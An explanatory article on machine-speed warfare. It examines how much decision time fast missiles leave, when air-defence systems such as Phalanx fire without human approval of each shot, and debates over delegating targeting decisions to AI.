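# Machine-speed warfare and the delegation of time-critical military decisions to AI

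## What machine-speed warfare means

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which computers sense, decide and act faster than a person could usefully step in. Militaries have automated parts of air and missile defence for decades. AI software now also helps choose targets, plan strikes and defend networks, and officials, especially in the United States, argue that it will have to do more.

At about 11:30 p.m. local time on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. Such missiles usually skim low over the water, so a ship's radar cannot detect them until they come over the horizon. American destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close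 To Destroyer*. This one got within about a mile, and Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* put it seconds from impact. The ship destroyed it with Phalanx, a computer-controlled, radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. A defence official confirmed the distance in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) but would not comment on why the ship had used its last-ditch weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether the radar detected the missile late, an interceptor missed, or somebody hesitated.

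The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. On the Gravely, the radar had to find the missile, fix its position and track it. A person or a machine then had to match a weapon to the missile and fire it, and the crew had to judge whether the missile was gone or needed another burst. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to result. Decision time is the part of an engagement left for thinking after subtracting detection, delays in the ship's own systems and the flight of the defender's weapon. If many missiles arrive together, the same few seconds have to cover all of them. A saturation attack is one with more simultaneous targets than the defence can process or shoot at.

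The OODA loop, devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd in the early 1970s, describes a contest between two combatants, whereas the kill chain describes an attack on one target. Each combatant observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes again to see what changed. Boyd held that whoever completes the loop faster, or more effectively, gains the advantage, because the opponent is still reacting to a situation that has already passed. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, and a combatant who gets this wrong only makes mistakes sooner by moving faster. Writers on AI and war tend to focus on speed and leave out the rest of the model. The model is loose enough to allow that, and some historians think it describes little more than how anybody learns and chooses.

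A force operates at machine speed when it senses, decides and acts before a person could meaningfully intervene. *Strategic Discontinuity in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2025) gives nearly the same definition and adds that the machine's loop typically takes 1 to 50 milliseconds, while a person's takes seconds to minutes. The definition is more useful than the numbers. A computer may classify a radar track in milliseconds, but an interceptor still needs seconds to reach its target. A ten-second engagement runs at machine speed if the person responsible needs fifteen seconds to understand what is going on.

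### Who decides

A decision support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The early ones ran on complex decision trees. Decision support systems have mainly been used in the observe and orient stages of Boyd's loop, where they turn raw intelligence into a picture that a commander can use.

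An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, whose first version the Federation of American Scientists summarised in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definition depends on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) therefore counts Israel's Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous. The directive classes even a much more advanced missile as semi-autonomous if it flies to a target a person picked.

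The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the system applies force only when a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system selects and fires on targets without authorisation, while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or can override the system.

Delegation means letting a machine make a class of decisions within limits that people set beforehand. A captain who switches a defensive gun to automatic has delegated the decision to fire on anything that approaches in a certain way. The captain still exercised judgment, but earlier and about a class of objects rather than a particular one. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* similarly describes automated air defence as completing engagements alone, under narrow conditions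 and using parameters that a human set in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes extending this pattern so that people command at the mission level and machines handle execution. It argues that controlling each action directly loses the speed that made the machines attractive.

### What "in the loop" can cover

The three phrases are a poor guide to how much control a person has. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity and the choice to let it act. Presumably a changed order alone would move the same drone from one category to another.

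Even when a person approves each action, how much judgment they exercise can vary widely. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch at a missile-warning centre, saw satellite data that indicated an American nuclear strike. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds at 50/50, relied on his gut feeling and correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight on cloud tops had caused the false alarm. Scharre's *Army of None* cites him as an example of a human "in the loop". By contrast, a user of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and adding nothing beyond "a stamp of approval" (quoted in Hill and Gerras, 2026).

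Petrov and the Lavender user both count as a human in the loop. Petrov could check one sensor against another and was willing to disbelieve the machine. The Lavender user had 20 seconds to decide, with more cases waiting. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, also describe a less visible shift, in which a reviewer who cannot keep up starts approving recommendations in bundles. A human still approves every bundle but knows less and less about what is in it. The reviewer has in effect moved from in the loop to on the loop, though everyone still says "in the loop." This is more a prediction about high-intensity war than a finding, but the Lavender testimony suggests that people do behave this way under heavy workloads.

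The rule that a person must select the target can also be ambiguous. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

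### The argument in its simplest form

The case for giving machines a part in these decisions is short. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, contains the core of it: AI can compress observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed. Laid out in full, with the question that each step raises, it goes like this:

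1. Attacks are getting faster. Missile flight times bear on this, and so does the interval between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it.
2. People cannot decide that fast. This depends on how much decision time is left, on what a person would be checking, and on whether people could make the decision in advance.
3. A late decision is a lost one. For a ship under fire this is close to literally true. For a planned strike, or a race with a rival's faster forces, it needs a separate argument.
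4. So machines must help people decide, or decide for them. Helping and deciding are different conclusions, and evidence for the need for help is not yet evidence for delegation.

The argument also assumes, though its advocates say so less often, that a fast machine decision is likely to turn out better than a slow human one, even after accounting for mistakes. This is easy to accept if the worst mistake is a wasted burst of gunfire, but much harder if the machine might shoot down an airliner or cause escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. The legal limits on delegation and the evidence on what human checkers catch also bear on this assumption. For this reason, the same Cipher Brief piece, which broadly favours moving faster, distinguishes reversible actions, such as automatically patching an isolated computer, from irreversible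 ones, such as an automatic lethal strike.

### Imposed and chosen time pressure

People who say that a late decision is a lost one tend to conflate two situations. In the first, an incoming weapon sets the deadline. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reported that crews on American destroyers in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what. In remarks to CBS quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Under this imposed time pressure, the defender cannot ask for more time, and waiting is usually a bad choice.

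In the second situation, chosen time pressure, a force sets its own deadline because it wants to strike faster than the enemy can react. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, and AI-assisted systems helped achieve that tempo, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A thousand strikes in a day works out to roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, according to War on the Rocks.

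That figure is rough because it assumes one reviewer handling targets one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per target, and planners may have vetted many of the targets before the war began. Whatever the true figure was, the United States chose the pace, since no incoming weapon forced it to carry out the thousandth strike on the first day rather than the second.

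Slowing down would have carried risks, since targets move and hide, and missile launchers that survive the first day can fire on the second. Anyone defending delegation when a military chooses its own time pressure must show that these risks outweigh the harm from errors made in haste. Delegation is easier to justify for the ship, because it will be hit if the decision isn't fast. The machine's task is also easier there, because an object closing on a warship at high speed over open water is easier to classify than a building in a city. War on the Rocks gives an example of a decision that no sensor can settle, which is whether to strike a commander who is a lawful target but is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire.

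The distinction is not always clear. A mobile launcher that is about to fire imposes a deadline on whoever is hunting it. More importantly, the tempo one side chooses becomes a deadline for the other, which is how a wish for speed turns into a claimed need for it. The Cipher Brief piece, for example, argues that if adversaries are willing to remove human review, a review step that once seemed prudent becomes a handicap. That may be right, but it is a claim about what adversaries do and what they gain from it, and the speed of missiles is not evidence for or against it.

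### Where the idea came from

Automated defence is much older than the current argument. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began connecting its radars to large computers in SAGE, a network that tracked approaching aircraft and helped direct interceptors towards them. The Navy began fitting automated Phalanx guns to its ships around 1980. Both systems were built to cope with time pressure imposed by attackers, first Soviet bombers and then anti-ship missiles. Boyd saw speed as something to use against an opponent, and advocates of chosen speed later took most of their vocabulary from his OODA loop.

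Pentagon talk about AI from the mid-2010s covered both the speed that threats impose and the speed that a force chooses to pursue. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, was promoting the "Third Offset", an effort to regain a technological edge over rival powers. In November 2015, as Pellerin (2015) reported for the Pentagon's news service, he named cyber attacks and missiles arriving at Mach 6 as problems that need "a learning machine that helps you solve that problem right away". In 2016 he predicted that the new technology would "change the human OODA loop", but insisted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, that the aim was to accelerate human control, not replace it. By January 2017 he had told Joint Force Quarterly (2017), a US military journal, that the point was "achieving effects on the battlefield faster", not only deciding faster.

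The word "hyperwar" came to describe a bolder version of the idea. It dates at least to the Second World War, when it meant war in several theatres at once (MeriTalk, 2018). John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, gave it a new sense in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) described swarms of weapons that make decisions in real time, independently of people. Elsewhere Husain and Allen wrote that they expected the main result to be minimal human decision-making in most of the processes needed to wage war. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), on a US defence university's website, repeated the idea and called for safer and more explainable AI. The 2017 article was a forecast that made its case through imagined vignettes. Husain also had a commercial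 interest in the forecast, though that does not make it wrong.

Officials have since put more emphasis on speed as a goal. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, spoke of faster decisions for commanders in November 2023, she also gave an assurance that a human is always responsible for the use of force. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" warfighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered faster adoption of AI. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it,"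 he said, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Two weeks earlier, critics at a Washington hearing had the opposite worry, that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. KJZZ reported that three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

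## How much time a fast missile leaves

How long a defender has to decide depends mostly on geometry and speed. A rough calculation leaves out a good deal, but it shows which delays faster software could shorten.

### From the horizon to the last useful shot

A radar beam runs almost straight while the Earth curves away below it. The distance at which a low-flying missile first comes into view is the radar horizon, roughly

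horizon (km) ≈ 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

where h1 is the height of the antenna and h2 the height of the missile, both in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends the beam slightly downwards and carries it a little past the geometric horizon. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 28 km.

Suppose the radar detects the missile at a distance R, and the missile flies straight at the ship at speed v. The crew wants to destroy it no closer than a distance r, since wreckage from a very near hit can still strike the ship and an interceptor needs room to steer. The missile reaches r after (R − r)/v seconds. An interceptor flying at speed u takes r/u seconds to get there, so it has to leave the launcher that much sooner. The ship's own systems use up another s seconds confirming the track and readying the weapon. Decision time is what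 remains:

decision time = (R − r)/v − r/u − s

With r at 5 km, u at 1 km/s and no system delay, a subsonic missile at 0.3 km/s leaves about 75 seconds minus 5, or 70 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for two faster missiles, again with a 20-metre antenna, a 1 km/s interceptor and no system delay.

| Missile | Height | Speed | Detection range | Closest intercept | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
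| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 5 m | 0.3 km/s | 28 km | 5 km | about 70 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 5 m | 0.85 km/s | 28 km | 5 km | about 22 s |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | 30 km | 2 km/s | 732 km | 30 km | about 320 s |

The hypersonic weapon flies more than twice as fast as the supersonic sea-skimmer but leaves the defender about fifteen times as long to decide, because at 30 km up it crosses the horizon more than 700 km away. A real radar may lack the power to detect it at that distance. Wright and Tracy estimated in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023) that radars could detect such gliders at about 400 km or longer. At 400 km the decision time falls to about two and a half minutes, still seven times what the supersonic sea-skimmer allows.

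The other two figures are also upper limits. Vice Admiral Cooper's figure of 9 to 15 seconds for a captain in the Red Sea is far below 70, but the 70 seconds would shrink to about 13 if the radar picked the missile out of the sea clutter at 15 km instead of 28 and the ship's systems took 15 seconds to confirm what it was. Cooper may also have had faster missiles in mind.

Raising the radar gives a ship more time than speeding up its crew. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 km against the same sea-skimmers. On geometry alone, that increases the 22 seconds to more than seven minutes, if the aircraft can detect the missile at that distance and pass the track to the ship.

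### Many missiles, one operator

If several missiles arrive together and one person takes 15 seconds to approve each engagement, the top of Cooper's range, that person has time to approve engagements against four subsonic sea-skimmers, one supersonic sea-skimmer, or 21 gliders. A ten-second system delay hardly changes the count for the subsonic missiles or the gliders, but it cuts the supersonic count from one to zero because less than 12 seconds remain for a 15-second approval.

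Faster approval has limited benefit. At five seconds per approval, the limit for supersonic missiles rises to four, but an operator probably cannot check much in five seconds. A second operator doubles the limit only if the two can split the targets without conferring. The remaining option is to approve a whole raid at once, which restores the time to decide but reduces the judgment applied to each target, as Hill and Gerras feared would happen with bundled targets.

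This calculation assumes that the launchers can fire fast enough and that the radar can guide every interceptor at once. Either may limit the number of targets a battery can engage before the operator does. With gliders, one of them almost certainly would, since few batteries could fire on 21 targets in five minutes with any hope of stopping them all.

### Firing, looking, and firing again

A crew that fires one interceptor and waits to see whether it worked saves ammunition if the shot succeeds, but it pays for the wait twice. Call the time needed to assess the result a. While the crew assesses and the second interceptor flies out, the missile keeps coming, so the first interception has to happen farther away. The missile gets to that farther point sooner, and the first interceptor takes longer to reach it. The total cost in decision time is

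(a + r/u) × (1 + v/u)

With five seconds for assessment, waiting to see the result of the first shot before firing a second takes 13 seconds against the subsonic missile and leaves 57 for the first decision. Against the supersonic missile, it takes 18.5 seconds and leaves three. If a person must also spend 15 seconds approving the second shot, the crew still has 38 seconds for the first decision against the subsonic missile. There is not enough time against the supersonic one, so the crew would have to authorise both shots at the outset, which amounts to delegating the second.

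For the glider, this uses up 105 seconds, which in theory leaves more than three minutes. But the first interceptor would have to meet the glider about 100 km out, and Patriot-type interceptors protect an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius, according to Wright and Tracy. So a battery may well get only one try at a glider, even though its crew has minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) also warns that late detection may allow only one intercept attempt.

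The alternative is to fire two interceptors at once. If each has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the other, both methods stop 91 per cent of missiles. Firing in pairs uses two interceptors per missile, while firing a second only if the first misses uses 1.3 on average. A crew short of time will fire pairs, but one short of interceptors would much rather wait, and Ukraine's crews have lately been short of both time and interceptors.

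### What hypersonic weapons change

Hypersonic weapons fly at Mach 5 or more, about a mile a second. A glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates from it and glides unpowered to its target, while a hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine. Longer-range ballistic missiles have always flown that fast. Gliders differ in that they can change course after leaving the rocket, according to the Congressional Research Service's May 2026 primer on boost-glide weapons.

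Flying low also shortens the warning time. A short-range ballistic missile on its most efficient path climbs to about a quarter of its range, so one that flies 1,000 km peaks at roughly 250 km. At that height the radar horizon is more than 2,000 km away, twice the distance the missile has to travel, so a powerful enough radar at the target could detect it soon after launch. Ground radar cannot detect a glider at an altitude of 30 km until the glider has covered a good part of the journey.

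The glider also flies too low for some defences to reach. Wright and Tracy point out that America's long-range interceptors, the ground-based ones in Alaska and California and the ship-launched SM-3, cannot engage anything below about 100 km. THAAD, which covers the upper edge of the atmosphere, needs its target above about 40 km, and gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly lower than that. That leaves only the last layer, Patriot and similar interceptors, so the defender loses the earlier chances to shoot.

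Manoeuvring further reduces the chance of interception. To hit a weaving target reliably, an interceptor must be able to turn two to three times as hard as the target does. The sideways acceleration available to either one rises with the square of its speed, so their relative speed largely determines whether the interceptor can do this. Using estimates for the newest Patriot interceptor and a wedge-shaped glider, Wright and Tracy find that the interceptor must fly about as fast as its target when they meet. They put the Patriot interceptor's speed at about 1.8 km/s, or Mach 6. A glider that starts its final dive above about Mach 10 would stay faster than the interceptor for much of the way down. By the same rule, the 1 km/s interceptor in the table would probably miss despite having five minutes' notice, unless drag had already slowed the glider to about the interceptor's speed.

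The defender may not know who is under attack. Satellites would probably detect the launch, according to the primer, but nobody could predict the missile's path from it. The defenders of a city, an air base and a carrier group may all have the same minutes of warning without knowing whether to fire. They lack information more than time, and a faster decision based on the same information would be no better.

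### The sceptics' reply

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead of the same mass, launched on the same three-stage rocket over ranges of roughly 6,000 to 8,500 km. They based the glider on the HTV-2, which the Pentagon flew in 2010 and 2011. The glider reached its target somewhat sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc, but later than one on a depressed trajectory, a flatter, shorter path that reduces both flight time and maximum range. This is because drag slows the glider, while the ballistic warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. A glider that starts its glide at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km. Tracy and Wright concluded that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce a defender's response time.

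They argue that the infrared satellites that watch for rocket plumes should also be able to detect a glider, because its skin reaches well over 1,000 degrees. They estimate that a glider starting at 6 km/s would be bright enough for America's older warning satellites to detect for the first 19 minutes, about three-quarters of its maximum glide. The newer satellites could follow it for almost the entire glide. If the satellites then lost track of it, the glider could still turn at most 200 km to the side and fly 400 km onward, so an area about the size of Pennsylvania would remain under threat.

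Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, challenged several assumptions behind those brightness estimates, ran a more detailed simulation of the air flow, and found that the glider would be dimmer. Tracy and Wright replied that even the lower figures exceed what modern American sensors need. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, had said that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites in high orbit normally track. His statement is consistent with the modelling, because a rocket plume can be many times brighter than the faintest thing a satellite can detect. But detecting a glider is easier than tracking it well enough to aim an interceptor, and Pentagon officials were worried about tracking.

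The modelling is most persuasive for intercontinental weapons. In the model, the older satellites can no longer detect a glider once it slows to about 3.5 km/s, and the newer ones lose it at about 1.6 km/s. A regional weapon at 2 km/s, like the one in the table, would be invisible to the older satellites from the start and not far above the limit for the newer ones, though the satellites would still detect the launch from its booster.

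In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* reached a similar view when comparing missiles the United States might buy. Hypersonic missiles would probably survive no better than ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads, unless the enemy had very effective long-range defences. They would also cost about a third more, at $17.9 billion against $13.4 billion for 300 missiles and 20 years of upkeep. The office found them mainly useful against targets that are both well defended and extremely time-sensitive. Its reasoning applies less well when the United States is the defender. No potential American adversary had deployed such effective long-range defences, but the United States has built long-range interceptors, which a glider avoids.

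Michael White, who ran the Pentagon's hypersonics programme until 2023, takes the opposite view. In *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses*, White (2026) writes that high-speed weapons "dramatically compress the battlefield timescale". His consulting clients include Lockheed Martin and GE Aerospace, both of which supported his report. The disagreement is partly due to different baselines. White compares hypersonic missiles with subsonic ones, for which the relevant times are hours and days, while Tracy and Wright compare them with ballistic missiles. Both comparisons are fair, but the ballistic one matters more for decision time, because Russia and China already had fast ballistic missiles that defenders had to cope with.

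White's remedy is to put the greatest effort into destroying missiles before launch, partly with American hypersonic weapons, because a determined attacker can overwhelm any defence with numbers. This would also let the defender choose the deadline instead of having the attacker impose it.

### Better eyes and faster interceptors

The most promising way to gain time against gliders is to watch for them from space, where the horizon hardly matters. The Pentagon is building a network of low-orbit satellites to do this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025), satellites with a wide field of view are meant to spot a missile and cue more sensitive ones, called HBTSS, which can then send an interceptor data precise enough to aim with. In a March 2025 test with the Navy, HBTSS data was good enough to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic target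 and to simulate an engagement, though the test did not include an attempt to shoot the target down.

In the formula, such satellites raise R. Tracking from 1,500 km out would give the crew in the glider example nearly 12 minutes instead of five. Earlier warning would not bring the glider within reach of a short-range interceptor any sooner, so the Missile Defense Agency is also developing the Glide Phase Interceptor to hit gliders before they dive. Congress told the Pentagon to have a first version working by the end of 2029 and the full system by the end of 2032, but reports suggest delivery may slip to 2035. Wright and Tracy expect the interceptor would need to be considerably faster than today's, because it would meet gliders before the dive had slowed them.

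James Acton, a physicist quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought in 2018 that the military could very plausibly adapt the existing THAAD system to stop hypersonic missiles, but only over small areas, and that covering the continental United States would take an unaffordable number of batteries. THAAD's minimum intercept altitude of 40 km makes even small-area defence look hard without a new sensor. The Trump administration's Golden Dome programme, which began with an executive order in January 2025, includes hypersonic threats in its plans for defending the country, and the May 2026 primer reports that experts still disagree about its cost and feasibility. The most direct official assessment, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Ability to Defend Against a Hypersonic Missile Attack* (2026), is classified, with no redacted version.

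### What happened over Ukraine

Ukraine provides the largest public record of attempts to stop fast missiles. Its crews have "only minutes or seconds" to detect and intercept a ballistic missile, according to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). In the summer of 2023, Patriot batteries shot down all of the more than 30 ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv, Defense One (2024) reported.

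Interception results have since become much worse and more erratic. The Ukrainian air force shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025, and shot down or diverted seven of 13 on 9 July, according to American intelligence figures in Infostart's *Nagy csapás érte Ukrajnát a háborúban a Patriot rendszerek gyengülése miatt* (2025). The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency blamed Russian improvements that let missiles change trajectory in flight. These ballistic missiles had no glide vehicles, which lends some support to the sceptics' point that a missile can manoeuvre without one.

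On 15 June 2026, Kyiv's Patriots stopped 15 of 19 Russian ballistic missiles and five of six Zircon hypersonic cruise missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Patriot missiles run low, Ukraine scrambles for alternatives* (2026). A shipment of interceptors had arrived shortly before the attack. Overnight on 5 and 6 July, Ukraine stopped none of 23 Iskander-M ballistic missiles and none of six Zircon and Oniks missiles. A Bloomberg analysis, published in The Straits Times as *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, found that interception rates broadly followed announced deliveries of Patriot interceptors.

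The missiles did not become much faster in three weeks, nor the crews slower. Tactics may explain some of the change. Russia opens large raids with drones and cruise missiles to saturate the defences and distract radar operators, then fires a dozen or more Iskanders. It had been increasing the number of Iskanders for three months. Still, the June result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people or their software were simply too slow for hypersonic missiles. The published tallies do not include how many of those shots a person approved individually.

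By autumn the average interception rate had collapsed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions from September into late November, when a research group estimates that Russia launched 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. This slightly understates Ukraine's performance, because the 26 seem to include only ballistic missiles, while the 331 include 83 hypersonic ones. The air force's own tallies add eight hypersonic Zircons in September, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Forces down some 4,700 aerial targets, over 48,000 drones in Sept* (2026), and one in October, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026). Including those nine raises the rate only to about 11 per cent.

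National averages also don't show where the interceptors are. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in September that air defences had stopped 60 per cent of the ballistic missiles in one attack on Kyiv, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026). Batteries elsewhere had few interceptors to fire. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot interceptors, some of which European governments had already paid for. Supply would be tight even without the delay. Lockheed Martin makes 650 of the most capable Patriot interceptors a year, and Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia can build about 120 ballistic missiles a month, or 1,440 a year. At those rates, Lockheed Martin's entire output could not supply one interceptor per missile, let alone two.

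### Which delays software can shorten

The formula makes it fairly clear that AI could help only with the time software and people take to respond, because it cannot move the horizon, slow the missile or speed up the interceptor's flight. In the supersonic case, the missile reaches the ship about 32 seconds after crossing the horizon. It takes nearly six of those seconds to cover the last 5 km, and the interceptor's flight takes another five, which leaves about 22 seconds for software and people to share.

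Some of that share is work that computers do well. They can turn scattered radar returns into a track, judge whether the track is a missile or something harmless, and assign interceptors. Assignment is the clearest case. With ten incoming missiles and four batteries that could each engage any of them, there are more than a million ways to divide the targets, too many for an officer to compare in 20 seconds. If better software cut the system delay from ten seconds to one, the operator's count would stay at four for subsonic sea-skimmers and rise from 20 to 21 for gliders. For the supersonic missile it would rise from zero to one, so the nine seconds saved would determine whether a person could approve the shot at all.

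Better software helps tell warheads from decoys when the sensor has recorded a difference that people would miss or find too late. But above the atmosphere a light decoy travels alongside a heavy warhead, and if the two look alike to the sensor, no algorithm can separate them until the air starts to slow the decoy. Wright and Tracy note that waiting for this could stop THAAD from launching in time to intercept above 40 km, its minimum intercept altitude.

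Some analysts have argued that American command systems could not process data fast enough to stop a hypersonic weapon, and that future systems may need autonomous functions. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2019 think-tank primer for the first claim and an opinion article from the same year for the second. Both sources predate the new tracking satellites and most current AI. Faster processing would help against a glider, particularly in merging data from many sensors into one track, but two and a half to five minutes is long enough that a decision about a single target does not have to be made at machine speed. The argument for removing the person from the decision is much stronger for a supersonic sea-skimming missile, and stronger still for several of them.

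Software might also save interceptors. Assessing the first shot faster makes it practical to wait for the result before firing a second, and assigning targets well keeps two batteries from firing at the same missile. Predicting where missiles will land would let a crew ignore those heading for open fields. But a manoeuvring missile's landing point can't be predicted reliably until late in the flight, and a crew that guesses wrong lets a missile hit a city while it still has interceptors to fire.

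## Weapons that fire without approval of each shot

A supersonic sea-skimming missile leaves a ship's crew about 22 seconds at best to respond, and navies accepted long ago that a person cannot approve every shot against a salvo of them. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces autonomous functions in American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, before such missiles existed. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, list 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They warn that published descriptions are often vague and that outsiders know little about the rules crews follow when using the automatic functions.

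### One Phalanx engagement

Phalanx, the gun that saved USS Gravely, is the easiest of these systems to follow because one mounting does everything. Its development followed the loss of the Israeli destroyer Eilat, which Egyptian missile boats sank in 1967. In automatic mode, according to Watts and Bode, an engagement goes like this:

1. A search radar detects an inbound object at about 10 miles. The software starts a track and gives it a priority.
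2. The software tests whether the object is a threat.
3. At about 5 miles a second radar, with a narrower and more precise beam, locks on.
4. At about 2 miles the gun opens fire. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer shifts its aim to bring the two together.
5. The gun keeps firing until the missile breaks up or veers off, then turns to the next threat or stops.

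The distances translate into the following times to impact, for the two sea-skimmers used earlier.

| Step | Distance | Subsonic (0.3 km/s) | Supersonic (0.85 km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects | 10 miles | 54 s | 19 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 5 miles | 27 s | 9 s |
| Gun opens fire | 2 miles | 11 s | 4 s |

Phalanx can also recommend firing and leave the decision to an operator. An operator who starts checking at lock-on has about 16 seconds before the gun should open fire on the subsonic missile, and less than six seconds for the supersonic one. Watts and Bode report that crews use the automatic mode when they think they lack time to deliberate. Ammunition is also limited, since a full drum of 1,550 rounds lasts 21 seconds at 75 rounds a second. Firing continuously at two subsonic missiles, starting when each is 2 miles away, would empty it.

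To decide whether an object is a threat, the computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and maximum that the operator can adjust. The computer does not check for a reply from identification friend or foe (IFF), the transponder system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. A friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship would presumably be classed as a threat. The safeguards are that its pilot has no reason to fly that way and that the crew can leave the gun on standby until it expects an attack.

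Leaving a Phalanx gun on standby is risky. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose crew was not expecting an attack and had its Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

Accidents with the Phalanx gun switched on have had different causes. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone and then fired at the falling wreck, which its software still classed as a threat. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship and killed an officer. In 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri four times, without injuring anyone. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, with its gun under manual control, shot down an American aircraft that was towing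 a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely, and a review board found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

Later versions of the gun gave operators a larger role against slower targets. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs the whole sequence by itself, though the maker of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun would dispute this. But the current version, Block 1B, also has a camera, and its control stations let operators identify helicopters and small boats by eye before firing. The Navy evidently thought there was time for this check when a target takes a minute or more to arrive.

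### What crews set beforehand on Aegis and Patriot

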